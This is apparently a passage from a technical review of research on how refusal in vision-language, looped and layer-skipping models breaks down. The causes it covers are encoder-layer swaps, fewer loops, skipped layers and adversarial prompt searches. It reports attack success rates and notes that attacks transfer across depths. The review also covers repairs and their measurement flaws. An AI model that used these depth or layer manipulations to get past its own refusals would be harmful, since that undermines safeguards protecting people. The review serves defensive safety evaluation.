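Accuracy improved modestly over plain LLaVA-1.5, from 62.0% to 63.8% on GQA, a test of questions about images, and from 64.3% to 66.8% on the broader MMBench.

The other approach adds features inside the language model. In *DeepStack* (2024), an early layer of the language model processes its input as usual, and the model then adds a set of extra vectors s_i to the states at the image positions:

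h_i = Layer_i(h_(i−1)) + s_i.

The original DeepStack splits the vectors from its high-resolution copy of the image into sets, each the same size as the ordinary image input, so that each extra vector is added to the hidden state for the same part of the image. In Qwen3-VL, the features added at each of the first three language-model layers are s_i = P_i(e_(k_i)), where e_(k_i) is the output of encoder level k_i and P_i is the projector for that level. Nothing is added directly to the text tokens, which receive information from the added features through attention in later layers.

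### What happened when researchers swapped layers

Every layer of the encoder produces vectors of the same size, so anyone running the model can stop the encoder at layer l and send P(e_l) to the language model instead of P(e_24), without changing the image, the request or any weights. Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) did this with LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision in *Unfair Alignment*. Their 2025 paper also tested LLaVA-NeXT and introduced a repair.

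The text of each request was harmful and the image was harmless. The smallest test set combined ten requests with ten pictures, such as a city skyline and a television, to make 100 prompts. Another paired requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with everyday photographs from a dataset called COCO. The remaining set came from JailBreakV-28K, a benchmark of attacks on vision-language models. Llama Guard, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, judged the replies, and three volunteers rated a sample of them without knowing which layer had produced which reply. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5:

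| Test set | Judge | Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–16 | Layers 17–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts | Llama Guard | 75.38% | 70.00% | 48.50% |
| 100 prompts | Volunteers | 29.54% | 55.10% | 66.00% |
| AdvBench with COCO | Llama Guard | 83.33% | 53.53% | 51.20% |
| AdvBench with COCO | Volunteers | 39.70% | 83.33% | 64.38% |
| JailBreakV-28K | Llama Guard | 53.79% | 49.33% | 48.62% |

As measured by Llama Guard, early layers were worse than late ones by 27 percentage points on the 100 prompts and by 32 on AdvBench, but by only 5 on JailBreakV-28K. The volunteers, however, rated the early layers' replies least harmful on both the 100 prompts and AdvBench, and the late layers' replies most harmful on the 100 prompts.

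The volunteers agreed closely with one another (their Fleiss' kappa was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), so careless rating is an unlikely explanation. But each volunteer rated only 200 replies, covering two test sets, three groups of layers, and the model before and after repair. If the replies were split evenly, each figure would be based on about 17 of them, with a margin of error of roughly 24 points either way. That is too few to rank the middle and late layers, but the low ratings for the early layers are harder to attribute to chance.

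A more likely explanation is that many early-layer replies were poor but not harmful. Bachu and colleagues report that early exits sometimes led to incomplete or incoherent text, and that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe a single Cyrillic letter and a reply that agreed to help but contained no instructions. On harmless questions about images, LLaVA-1.5 answered 74.14% correctly with features from the late layers, 47.25% with the middle ones and 24.80% with the early ones. The model was not trained to use features from these earlier layers, and with the early ones it lost much of its competence as well as some of its refusals.

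#### The missing baseline

The most useful comparison would be with the default layer, the one people actually use. Bachu and colleagues give its rate only as a point on a graph. Their table includes it in the late group, whose 48.50% average also covers seven layers not used in normal operation. They show individual requests that LLaVA-1.5 refused in its normal configuration but answered when it ran on features from layer 9 or 15. These examples show that changing the layer can remove a refusal, but not how often it does.

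*Unfair Alignment* reports a rate of at most 33% for any layer from 17 to 24 on its own set of 100 prompts, which gives a rough upper limit for the default rate under the same scoring. But its averages for the three groups are 50.0%, 46.6% and 21.4%, each at least 23 points below the later paper's. Both papers describe the same model, prompt recipe and judge, and their toxicity scores, which come from a separate tool, match almost to the last digit. This suggests that the replies were the same and that something about the judging changed. If so, how Llama Guard was run affected the results about as much as the choice of layer did.

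#### The other two models

Llama 3.2 Vision held up much better. In the 2024 results, it complied with an average of 13.7% of harmful requests at layers 1–10, 0.4% at layers 11–20 and 1.3% at layers 21–32. One early layer reached 58%, so the other nine averaged about 9%. For LLaVA-NeXT, Bachu and colleagues plot uneven rates across the layers and give examples of requests the model normally refused but answered at layers 10 and 12.

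They suggest that Llama 3.2 did better because its safety training included images, whereas LLaVA-1.5 had only the safety training of its language model. The two models differ in many other ways, including their encoders and the size of their language models, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. If they are right, though, it is good news for fusion, because it would mean that safety training with images generalizes to most encoder layers, including ones whose features the model never received on their own.

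### The repair and its limits

Bachu and colleagues repaired LLaVA-1.5 by running PPO on features from a chosen encoder layer l. They gave the language model P(e_l) instead of P(e_24) with each harmful request, and otherwise used PPO and a reward model as usual. They kept the encoder frozen and updated small matrices added to the language model rather than its full set of weights.

Bachu and colleagues support the method with a known bound on how much an update can hurt:

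J(new) ≥ L(new) − 4εγd²/(1 − γ)².

J is the updated model's expected total reward, and L is an estimate of J based on the old model's replies. The penalty grows with the square of d, the largest difference between the two models' output probabilities. ε is the largest amount by which any reply does better or worse than expected, and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. An update that raises L by more than the penalty must therefore increase the expected reward. The bound holds whichever layer supplies the features, but it applies to reward, which may not reflect harm. Before the repair, the reward model gave early-layer replies an average score of 0.57 and late-layer ones −0.52, although Llama Guard had rated the early layers most harmful.

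The appendices compare the repair with supervised fine-tuning on the same harmful requests and check for over-refusal, using 150 harmless requests from a benchmark called XSTest that sound dangerous, each paired with a photograph:

| Measure | Version of LLaVA-1.5 | Early | Middle | Late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, 100 prompts | Original | 75.38% | 70.00% | 48.50% | 64.62% |
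| | Supervised fine-tuning | 51.22% | 69.00% | 45.21% | 55.14% |
| | Layer-wise PPO | 45.15% | 47.50% | 21.25% | 37.96% |
| Accuracy on image questions | Original | 24.80% | 47.25% | 74.14% | 48.73% |
| | Layer-wise PPO | 24.85% | 46.52% | 73.32% | 48.23% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Original | 8.4% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 4.7% |
| | Layer-wise PPO | 6.5% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 4.0% |

The repair clearly made the model safer, and the volunteers agreed. By their ratings, average harmful compliance on the 100 prompts fell from 50.21% to 16.74%. It did so without much cost in accuracy or over-refusal. (The average accuracy of 48% looks poor only because it includes the early layers.)

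Supervised fine-tuning did much less than PPO, and almost nothing for the middle layers. Bachu and colleagues think it overfitted because it trains the model to reproduce particular tokens. That is plausible, but the comparison was not quite even, because only PPO used a reward model trained on a large set of human preferences.

It is less clear that the repair fixed the unevenness between layers, which was its purpose. As measured by Llama Guard, the gap between early and late layers on the 100 prompts shrank only from 27 points to 24. On AdvBench it grew from 32 points to 46, because late-layer compliance fell to 21.60% while early-layer compliance remained at 67.89%. On JailBreakV-28K it grew from 5 points to 15. The late layers often improved the most, although they needed the least improvement. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving LLaVA-1.5 its first safety training with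 images, rather than from training it on unfamiliar layers in particular.

The average for JailBreakV-28K fell the most, from 50.58% to 10.50%, but its requests come from the same collection as the training requests. On AdvBench, the average fell only to 42.42%.

It is also unclear whether the repaired model is one model or several. The conference's plain-language summary of the 2025 paper describes one model that learns to refuse across several layers, but the appendix describes aligning one layer at a time. It leaves a single repair for all layers to future work, partly because the layers represent images so differently. The averages after repair probably combine results from separate versions of LLaVA-1.5, each trained for one layer. An operator who varies the exit layer between requests therefore could not assume that a single set of weights would achieve 37.96%.

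### Does the result carry over to fusion?

Bachu and colleagues name Yao and colleagues' connector as an example of a design that increases the risk, but did not test it. Yao and colleagues tested it on 19 image and video benchmarks, all of which measure visual understanding rather than refusal.

The case for carrying the result over is that fusion, like the swap, sends early-layer features to a language model whose safety training may never have included them. In the swap, though, the projector hasn't seen them either. Suppose that the projector is a single matrix W. LLaVA-1.5 learned W from late-layer features, so stopping at layer 9 produces We_9, where W has had no chance to adapt to e_9. A fused projector multiplies the joined vector, which amounts to

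W_1g_1 + W_2g_2 + W_3e_24,

and it learns each of the three blocks of weights from the features that the block handles. If the additional features were no use, training could shrink W_1 and W_2 towards zero and recover something close to the ordinary model. The language model also gets used to the combined result during 665,000 conversations. There is little reason to expect the incoherence of the early exits, and the compliance rates in the tables above are no guide to what a fused model would do.

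Part of the finding still holds. The pictures in these tests were irrelevant to the requests, yet changing how the encoder represented them sometimes changed whether LLaVA-1.5 refused. Refusal in that model was evidently fragile when the image vectors changed. Fusion changes those vectors, but so does a new encoder or a higher resolution. This is a reason to repeat the safety tests after any of these changes, not just fusion.

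Du and colleagues' recolouring experiment suggests that Qwen3-VL's added features often have little influence on its answers, so they may also have little influence on refusal. But designs like these can make a model better at reading. The original DeepStack scored 11.0 points higher than LLaVA-1.5 on DocVQA, a test of questions about documents. A model that reads small print better can also read a harmful request in small print that a weaker model would have missed. If compliance rose for that reason, the cause would be a new capability rather than a failure of refusal to generalize, and a test should be able to distinguish the two.

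### An experiment that would decide it

Yao and colleagues have already built most of what the experiment needs. They compared fused and single-layer models with the same encoder, language model and training data, and released their code. Researchers could train both designs again and divide each into three versions: one with no further safety training, one with safety training on text alone, and one with safety training on text and images together, with the images passing through the model's own connector. For each version, the quantity of interest is

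D = harmful compliance of the fused model − harmful compliance of the single-layer model.

If D is close to zero in all three versions, fusion adds no particular risk. If D is positive after text-only safety training but disappears once the safety data includes images, developers can easily fix the problem by running their image safety data through the fused model. The claim that fusion itself makes safety training harder requires D to stay positive even with images in the safety data.

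A fourth version would be worth adding, to copy what a developer might do when upgrading a product. The researchers would give the single-layer model safety training with images, then switch it to fused features and train it on ordinary image conversations. The fused states would then be covered only by capability training, and that later training could also weaken the refusals the model had already learned. Fusion is probably more likely to cause trouble in this version than in the other three.

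The requests should come in three forms: text alone, text with an irrelevant picture, and text printed inside the picture at several sizes. A higher rate that appears only with small print would suggest that the model is better at reading text in images. Harmless requests in the same forms would show any over-refusal. Because Llama Guard and the volunteers disagreed so much, incoherent replies and empty promises of help should each have their own category, and people should check a sample of replies from every version.

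Ten requests with ten pictures each would be far too few. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p and q at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/(p − q)²

independent requests. Telling 20% from 25% takes about 1,090, roughly twice as many as AdvBench contains. Telling 20% from 30% takes about 290. Putting the same requests to both models and comparing them pair by pair would usually reduce these numbers.

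Results also vary by chance between training runs, so each design needs several runs. Yao and colleagues' second training stage took nine hours on eight A100 GPUs with the standard 576 image tokens. Three runs of each of the two designs would take 54 hours on the same hardware, plus time for the first stage and the safety training. That is a small amount of compute for answering a question about a design that released models already use.

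A reviewer can't build the single-layer twin for a model that someone else has trained, such as Qwen3-VL. Switching off the added features is a poor substitute because it puts the model in a state it wasn't trained in, which raises the same difficulties as the early exits. A gentler test is to replace one harmless picture's added features with those from another harmless picture, keep the main image input unchanged, and see whether refusals change. The combination is unusual, but each part is like the inputs the model was trained on. If refusal rates hardly change, the added features are unlikely to cause trouble with ordinary images, although an attacker who can adjust an image pixel by pixel might still exploit them.

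## Checking models that can run at different depths

Developers build models with adaptive depth to run at several depths, whereas LLaVA-1.5 was not designed to run on a shortened image encoder. Operators save money by choosing a shallow depth. Three studies from October 2026 measured refusal in adaptive-depth models. All found that refusal can change sharply with depth, but they differ on which depths are dangerous and what kind of training helps.

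### How depth can vary

A looped model applies one block of layers, f, to its own output:

h_(k+1) = f(h_k, x),

where x is the input and h_k is the internal state after k loops. The Ouro models repeat their whole stack of layers up to four times. Huginn-0125 repeats only a middle block, between fixed entry and exit sections, and its developers trained it with an average of 32 repetitions.

An operator can set the number of loops, or an Ouro model can stop by itself. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, gave it an exit gate, a small network that estimates after each loop t the probability λ_t of stopping there if the model has not already stopped. The probability of having stopped by loop n is

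1 − (1 − λ_1)(1 − λ_2)…(1 − λ_n),

and the model stops once this reaches a threshold that the operator sets. If λ_1 is 0.2 and λ_2 is 0.5, the value is 0.2 after one loop and 0.6 after two, so a threshold of 0.5 stops the model after the second loop.

To train the model and its gate together, Zhu and colleagues minimized

Σ p_t ℓ_t − βH(p)

for each predicted token. Here ℓ_t is the prediction error if the model answers after t loops, p_t is the probability of stopping there, and H(p) is larger when that probability is spread over several depths. Without the last term, the gate would tend to settle on the deepest loop. This matters for safety because capability training covered every depth. A shallow Ouro state is therefore not an untrained one, and the model is likely to stay competent there whether or not it refuses.

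Layer skipping lets an ordinary model run at a different depth for each token. Luo, Wang and Yan (2025), in *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs*, added FlexiDepth to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. In each of the last 16, a router gives each token a score between 0 and 1. Tokens that score above a threshold go through the layer as usual. For the rest, a small adapter network replaces most of the layer, but the layer still computes what later tokens need for attention. Luo and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only the routers and adapters, using the general instruction dataset Tulu-v2. Training included a penalty that grows with the square of the number of layers used. The resulting model skipped about eight layers per token and kept the original's average benchmark score. DiffSkip, a related system, skips only the MLP part of a layer.

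Even models that were not trained to run at different depths can sometimes do so. In *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) searched for ways to skip or repeat layers in ordinary pretrained models without further training. For more than 75% of the questions that a model already answered correctly, they found a shorter sequence of layers that also gave the right answer. The search checked candidate sequences against known answers, so it is not a practical way to run a model. But it does show that a model can remain competent when its layers run in a sequence it was not trained to use.

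### Fewer loops, fewer refusals

In earlier work, Zhu and colleagues reported that Ouro became less harmful on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests, as the loop count rose, even past the four loops used in training. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi and colleagues compared the loss of refusal at low loop counts with the loss of other abilities. They sent 260 harmful and 200 harmless requests to Ouro models at each depth, used another model to judge the replies, and measured accuracy on 120 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K.

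| Model | Loops | Harmful compliance | Refusal of harmless requests | Refusal gap (points) | Maths accuracy | Replies to harmful requests that were coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 1 | 27.0% | 40.0% | 26.4 | 43.3% | 58.5% |
| | 2 | 23.6% | 15.1% | 56.5 | 70.0% | 88.1% |
| | 3 | 11.7% | 12.0% | 72.6 | 71.7% | 92.3% |
| | 4 | 7.9% | 15.0% | 73.7 | 78.3% | 92.3% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 62.2% | 17.3% | 13.3 | 30.8% | 37.7% |
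| | 2 | 20.5% | 6.2% | 64.4 | 69.2% | 99.2% |
| | 3 | 5.4% | 7.2% | 78.5 | 79.2% | 99.6% |
| | 4 | 3.8% | 4.6% | 82.7 | 77.5% | 100% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 34.4% | 13.3% | 46.3 | 51.7% | 96.2% |
| | 2 | 5.4% | 6.1% | 80.1 | 78.3% | 100% |
| | 3 | 3.8% | 6.5% | 81.5 | 78.3% | 100% |
| | 4 | 3.5% | 5.0% | 83.4 | 80.0% | 100% |

When Ouro-1.4B-Thinking runs only two of its four loops, it keeps 89% of its maths accuracy but complies with harmful requests 20.5% of the time instead of 3.8%, or in 53 replies instead of about 10. An operator who tested only maths would see a modest loss of accuracy and might well accept it.

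The larger model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, gives less cause for concern. It complied with about 14 harmful requests at two loops, compared with 9 at full depth. Its compliance rose steeply only at one loop, where its maths accuracy had also fallen to 52%. Azizi and colleagues describe refusal as the ability that these models lose first. To test this, they compared the shares of the refusal gap and of maths accuracy that remained at one loop. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the share was 24 percentage points lower for refusal, with a 95% interval from 5 to 43. It was also lower for refusal in the other two models, but both intervals included zero.

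#### Could the measurement be at fault?

To keep garbled text from counting as harmful compliance, Azizi and colleagues discarded any reply in which more than 25% of the three-word sequences had appeared earlier in the reply, or more than 2% of adjacent word pairs repeated the same word. At one loop, this filter removed 62% of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's replies to harmful requests, so the 62.2% figure is based on only 98 replies. At two loops, it removed less than 1%, so the result there doesn't depend on the filter.

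They also measured refusal in four ways. One used the replies as written. Another cut off the model's reasoning and forced it to answer, in case it had used up its whole budget on thinking. A third shortened each reply to the same length at every depth. At two or more loops, these three methods gave refusal gaps within 3.5 points of one another.

The fourth method generates no text. It compares the probability that the model assigns to a sentence that starts to comply with the probability of a refusal. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave compliance the higher probability for 40.5% of harmful requests at full depth and 77.0% at one loop, while the share for harmless requests hardly changed. This is good evidence that the model's tendency to comply with harmful requests really changed. The method gives less support for such a change in the other models, and it found no effect in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. In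 Ouro-1.4B, the average margin moved towards compliance, but the share of harmful requests for which compliance was more probable fell slightly, from 89.5% to 87.0%.

#### Do ordinary models lose refusal first too?

For comparison, Azizi and colleagues removed layers from two ordinary models. Qwen3-1.7B kept 62.5% of its maths accuracy and 89.4% of its refusal gap after losing two of its 28 layers. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct also lost a larger share of its task ability than of its refusal gap.

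The filter makes this comparison less clear than it looks. It kept only 35% of Qwen3's replies to harmful requests at that setting. The refusal gap counts only the coherent replies, whereas the accuracy figure counts every answer, which makes refusal seem more durable. With one layer removed, the filter kept 98% of those replies, and the difference was small enough to be chance. (In Ouro the filter works against the main finding, because the loss of refusal is larger without it.)

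Even if the order is reversed, loops may not be the reason. Capability training prepared Ouro to answer after one or two loops, but Qwen3 had no training to run with layers missing, so it probably became less competent without them.

#### Did safety training fail to carry over?

We can't answer this directly from the Ouro results. Zhu and colleagues outline a training process that ends with reasoning examples rather than a separate safety stage, so it is unclear where Ouro's refusals come from or at which depths the model learned them.

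Huginn is a better test. The released model rarely refused harmful requests, so Azizi and colleagues trained it to refuse, calculating the error only after the final loop. The trained model complied with 3.1% of harmful requests at 32 loops, 4.0% at eight and 19.4% at four. Safety training at one depth therefore carried over well to a quarter of that depth, but much less well to an eighth. The study reports task accuracy only for Ouro, so it doesn't show whether Huginn performs well enough at four loops for anyone to want to run it that way.

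### Skipped layers, or the training that came with them?

In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) tested versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that skip layers, including one of their own, also called SafeDepth. Their main test used WildJailbreak, which contains adversarial harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them. HarmBench is a set of mostly direct harmful requests.

| Version | Harmful compliance, WildJailbreak | Harmful compliance, HarmBench | Refusal of harmless requests, WildJailbreak | Refusal of harmless requests, XSTest |
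|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full depth | 8.33% | 3.77% | 21.88% | 4.40% |
| FlexiDepth | 41.67% | 11.95% | 5.47% | 12.00% |
| DiffSkip | 31.25% | 11.95% | 7.81% | 12.00% |
| SafeDepth | 30.21% | 5.72% | 8.59% | 4.00% |

Part of the change on WildJailbreak is a general drop in refusals. FlexiDepth's rate of harmful compliance is 33 points higher than the full model's, and its refusal rate on harmless requests is 16 points lower. A uniform 16-point drop in refusals would account for about half the rise in harmful compliance. On XSTest, however, FlexiDepth refused more harmless requests than the full model did.

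The WildJailbreak rates correspond to 8, 40, 30 and 29 unsafe replies out of only 96, so SafeDepth leads DiffSkip on this test by a single reply. DiffSkip also fell into repetitive loops in 92% of its replies, and the study did not apply a text-quality filter like the one it used for Ouro.

#### Switching the layers back on

FlexiDepth differs from the original Llama in that tokens skip layers, and its routers and adapters learned from data that wasn't chosen to preserve refusal. To locate the problem, Li and Harris made the same FlexiDepth model run the layers it would have skipped. Restoring all of them cut harmful compliance on WildJailbreak from 41.67% to 7.6%, close to the original Llama's rate. Restoring them only while the model processed the prompt cut it to 9.6%, but restoring them only while it generated the reply left it at 36.4%. Most of the loss of refusal therefore came from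 skipping layers during prompt processing.

Switching the layers back on doesn't separate the two explanations. A token that goes through every layer never uses an adapter, so switching them on removes both the skipping and nearly all of the added training.

SafeDepth's training gives better evidence that the choice of layers itself affects safety. Li and Harris first trained a router and adapters to save computation while preserving the quality of the text. They then found requests that still drew unsafe replies, reversed the decision to run or skip one layer for all the prompt's tokens, and generated the reply again. If the new reply was safe, they narrowed the change down to individual tokens and trained the router to prefer the decisions that had worked. This second stage left the adapters and original weights unchanged, but it reduced harmful compliance on WildJailbreak from 46.80% to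 30.21% and refusal of harmless XSTest requests from 15.20% to 4.00%.

The adapters' training data may also matter, and two more versions of FlexiDepth would help show how much. One would keep the skipping but add refusals to the adapters' training data. The other would train the adapters on the original data, then run every layer and add the adapters' output on top, so that the model received the extra training without losing depth. If the first version refused about as reliably as the original Llama, the developer could keep the skipping and fix the data.

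How much computation a model skips is a poor guide to its risk. When Li and Harris restored one layer at a time during prompt processing, restoring either layer 18 or layer 20 cut harmful compliance from 50.0% to 21.9%, while restoring layer 32 had no effect. These rates are consistent with a sample of only 32 requests, so the ranking of layers is rough, but such a large gap between layers that add the same amount of computation is unlikely to be noise.

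#### Is there anything to gain?

The loss of safety is harder to accept because skipping doesn't save a lot of computation. On maths problems, SafeDepth used 29.7% less computation than the full model, but its accuracy was 66.64%, compared with 70.36% for the full model. On WildJailbreak, it used about a third more computation than the full model because its replies were on average twice as long. The full model often gave short refusals.

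Skipping layers doesn't necessarily save time. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (2026) reports that the official version of FlexiDepth ran 89.18% of its layers on ordinary requests and took 1.94% longer per token than the same model with every layer on. Luo and colleagues, who developed FlexiDepth, had already acknowledged that it did not yet make the model faster in practice.

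### Detecting harm without refusing it

Ouro-1.4B-Thinking complied with most harmful requests when run for a single loop, but this does not seem to be because it failed to recognize them as harmful. Azizi and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Given one of each, the probe ranked the harmful request higher 96.7% of the time after one loop and 98.6% of the time at full depth (this measure is the AUC, and chance is 50%).

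Li and Harris found something similar in Llama, where a probe at layer 16 scored 94.6%. For 62 of 200 harmful requests, a probe at layer 20 classified the request as harmful, but the model still gave a harmful answer.

A probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. To see what turns detection into refusal, Azizi and colleagues calculated a refusal direction:

u = (average state for requests the model refused) − (average state for requests it answered).

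After one loop of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the direction that produces a refusal had a cosine similarity of only 0.49 with the one at full depth, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which kept more of its refusals, the similarity was already 0.84. The researchers' explanation is that the early state contains the information about harm, but the refusal direction has not yet settled.

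The experiments support this only in part. Removing u from Ouro-1.4B at full depth cut its refusal of harmful requests from 95% to 13%, but the same edit lowered it only from 98% to 75% in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and from 95% to 89% in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Adding u at one loop raised Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's refusal of harmful requests from 32% to 91%, while its refusal of harmless ones rose less, from 49% to 69%. In the other two models, the edit raised both kinds of refusal by similar amounts. No model responded strongly and selectively to both edits, so the direction is probably only part of the mechanism.

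Li and Harris ran or skipped one later layer while the model processed the prompt. Skipping it turned a refusal into harmful compliance in six cases, and running a missing layer turned harmful compliance into a refusal in one. Another 170 refusals did not change. Later layers can therefore determine whether the model refuses after it has detected harm, but a single layer rarely does.

### Adversarial prompts can make deeper settings worse

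The results for Ouro might suggest that full depth is always the safest choice. Wang, Qi and colleagues, in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, tested this with three automated methods that search for wordings a model will not refuse. They built attacks against Ouro at each of its four depths and tried every attack at all four. With four collections of harmful requests, this made 192 combinations for each model. These are their results for the released models:

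| Model | Requests | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | Plain | 25.9% | 39.3% | 26.9% | 24.4% |
| | Adversarial | 29.9% | 48.9% | 61.8% | 61.1% |
| Ouro-2.6B | Plain | 41.1% | 21.7% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| | Adversarial | 48.1% | 70.2% | 72.9% | 71.5% |

On plain requests, both this study and Azizi and colleagues' found that cutting Ouro-1.4B from four loops to two raised its compliance with harmful requests by about 15 percentage points. Compliance at full depth differed, at 24.4% in this study and 7.9% in theirs, which is unsurprising because the studies used different requests and a different judge.

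With adversarial prompts, both models were safest at one loop, but this may have little to do with safety. Such prompts are often long or indirect, and a model that solves fewer than half of its maths problems at one loop may fail to follow them. Wang and colleagues also counted every reply, including any that were incoherent, which can greatly lower the measured rate of harmful compliance. When Azizi and colleagues ran the released version of Huginn for two loops, the rate was 38.1% across all replies but 90.5% across the coherent ones, of which there were only 42.

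Simpler attacks give a different pattern. Azizi and colleagues tried three fixed jailbreak templates, and the most effective one raised Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's harmful compliance to 71.7% at full depth and 83.0% at one loop. Deeper settings are therefore not always less safe under attack, and tests with plain requests can't be used to tell which depth is weakest against jailbreaks.

Attacks also transfer between depths. After preference training, Ouro-2.6B at three loops complied with 66.2% of the attacks built against it at two loops, slightly more than the 63.2% for attacks built at three loops. An attacker who knows only that a service uses Ouro could prepare attacks at all four depths and try each.

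### Two repairs without retraining

Azizi and colleagues found that the exit gate hardly distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, which weakens the hope that it would protect the model by spending more loops on harmful ones. With the gate set to exit most readily, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking used an average of 2.44 loops for harmful requests and 2.40 for harmless ones. The difference never exceeded 0.06 of a loop at any threshold in any of the three models they tested.

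The gate did better than this suggests in one case. When it used an average of 1.85 loops in Ouro-1.4B, the refusal gap was 70 points, almost the same as the 71 at full depth before filtering. Fixed loop counts with the same average computation would have given about 47. The other two models showed no such benefit, so the gate is not a dependable safeguard. Reviewers should still test a model with its gate on, because a fixed loop count may give a different result.

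The other repair would be to choose a loop count for each request. To see how well this could work, Azizi and colleagues simulated ideal choices by comparing the model's replies at every depth and picking the best one for each request. For Ouro-1.4B, this gave a refusal gap of 90 points with an average of 1.5 loops. Some of that gain is luck, because each request gets four attempts and only the best one counts.

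They then simulated a rule that could set one depth for all harmful requests and another for all harmless ones. It did little better than using a single depth for every request, and sometimes did worse. The depth at which the model behaves well varies between requests, and the harmful or harmless label does not predict it. A service that could label requests accurately enough to use this rule could also refuse the harmful ones without adjusting the depth.

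### Training at more than one depth

Azizi and colleagues had more success with training. They added small trainable matrices to Ouro-1.4B and trained them on 1,200 harmful requests with refusals, 600 ordinary instructions and 600 maths problems with solutions. In the standard version, they calculated the loss only from the model's output after the fourth loop. In the random-depth version, they picked one of the four loops at random for each example and calculated the loss from the output after that loop.

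| Training | Loops | Harmful compliance | Refusal of harmless requests | Refusal gap (points) | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 1 | 27.0% | 40.0% | 26.4 | 43.3% |
| | 2 | 23.6% | 15.1% | 56.5 | 70.0% |
| | 4 | 7.9% | 15.0% | 73.7 | 78.3% |
| Final loop only | 1 | 0.9% | 86.5% | 11.8 | 31.7% |
| | 2 | 1.2% | 44.9% | 53.9 | 61.7% |
| | 4 | 0.4% | 23.6% | 74.1 | 80.0% |
| Random depth | 1 | 0.8% | 58.5% | 39.9 | 30.0% |
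| | 2 | 1.2% | 27.5% | 70.1 | 66.7% |
| | 4 | 1.5% | 17.6% | 79.7 | 78.3% |

Both versions of the training nearly eliminated harmful compliance at every depth. At shallow depths, training only at the final loop achieved this by making the model refuse almost everything, and training at random depths reduced that over-refusal. The difference held across three random seeds. At one loop, the average refusal gap was 43 points with random depths and 7 with the final loop only, and the ranges did not overlap.

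The improvement has limits. At one loop, the model trained at random depths still refused more than half of all harmless requests, and its maths accuracy was 13 points lower than before. The model is much more useful at two loops.

The benefit of random-depth training is less clear on Huginn. Harmful compliance stayed at or below 4.0% at every depth from 1 to 32 loops with random-depth training, but rose to 19.4% at four loops with final-loop training. However, random-depth training also produced a smaller refusal gap at 4, 8, 16 and 32 loops (37.9 points versus 45.3 at four loops). It probably lowered harmful compliance partly by making the model refuse more harmless requests.

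#### Why averaging over depths seemed to fail

Wang and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. They compared ordinary DPO, which trains on preferences at the final depth, with a version called LoopDPO that averages the DPO loss over all four depths:

loss = −(1/4) Σ log σ(β[r_d(y⁺) − r_d(y⁻)]), summed over depths d.

Here r_d(y) is the log-probability of response y at depth d in the model being trained, minus its log-probability in a frozen copy. β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. Across all the adversarial tests on Ouro-1.4B, the harmful compliance rate was 21.89% with LoopDPO and 21.06% with ordinary DPO.

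Sampling depths at random instead of averaging over them cannot explain the difference, because the expected update is the same either way if each of the four depths is equally likely.

The two studies disagree much less when compared on the same measure. In Ouro-1.4B, random-depth training reduced harmful compliance no more than final-loop training did. Under one of Azizi and colleagues' jailbreak templates, the highest harmful-compliance rate at any depth was 23.3% with random-depth training and 15.5% with final-loop training. Random-depth training did reduce over-refusal. LoopDPO may have had the same benefit, but Wang and colleagues do not report over-refusal for it.

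The losses also differ in what they train the model to do. Azizi and colleagues trained the model to write refusals, while DPO only makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other. In 44% of the 73,907 pairs that Wang and colleagues used, both responses were unsafe. DPO can lower its loss on such a pair by making one unsafe response more likely, and averaging the loss over four depths trains the same preference at each depth.

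Their DPO and LoopDPO runs also began from a model that had already learned, at the final depth only, to draft an answer and check it before responding. In one published example, the DPO model outlines a harmful answer, notes that the answer breaks the rules, and then refuses. The classifier counted this as a successful attack, which makes sense if users can read the draft but may overstate the danger if the service hides it. Counting such drafts as attacks may also partly explain why harmful compliance after DPO was so much higher at four loops (35.4%) than at two (2.7%). Over-refusal probably contributes too, because the same model refused 63% of the harmless requests in XSTest at two loops, compared with 1.6% at four.

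#### How SafeBridge works

Wang and colleagues' method, SafeBridge, changes both the model and the loss. It reduced harmful compliance under attack to 4.56% on Ouro-1.4B and 9.85% on Ouro-2.6B.

All loops share the same weights, so an update that improves one depth can make another worse. SafeBridge gives loops two, three and four small adjustments of their own. If u is the output of layer k, the model replaces it with

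u × (1 + tanh a_(d,k)) + b_(d,k),

where the vectors a and b are different for each loop d and each layer. Training starts with both at zero, which leaves the model unchanged. SafeBridge also adds a weighted copy of the state after loop two to the state after loop three, and in the smaller model to the state after loop four as well. The reason for this bridge is that the models had behaved more safely at an earlier depth. Together, these additions increase the number of parameters by about 0.02%.

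The loss keeps DPO's comparison but adds a penalty for each response:

log(1 + exp(1 − ηβr_d(y))),

where η is +1 for a safe response and −1 for an unsafe one. The penalty falls as safe responses become more likely and unsafe ones less likely, so a pair of unsafe responses now pushes both down. SafeBridge also gives extra weight to whichever depth has the largest loss, and penalizes any response whose safety score gets worse from one supervised loop to the next.

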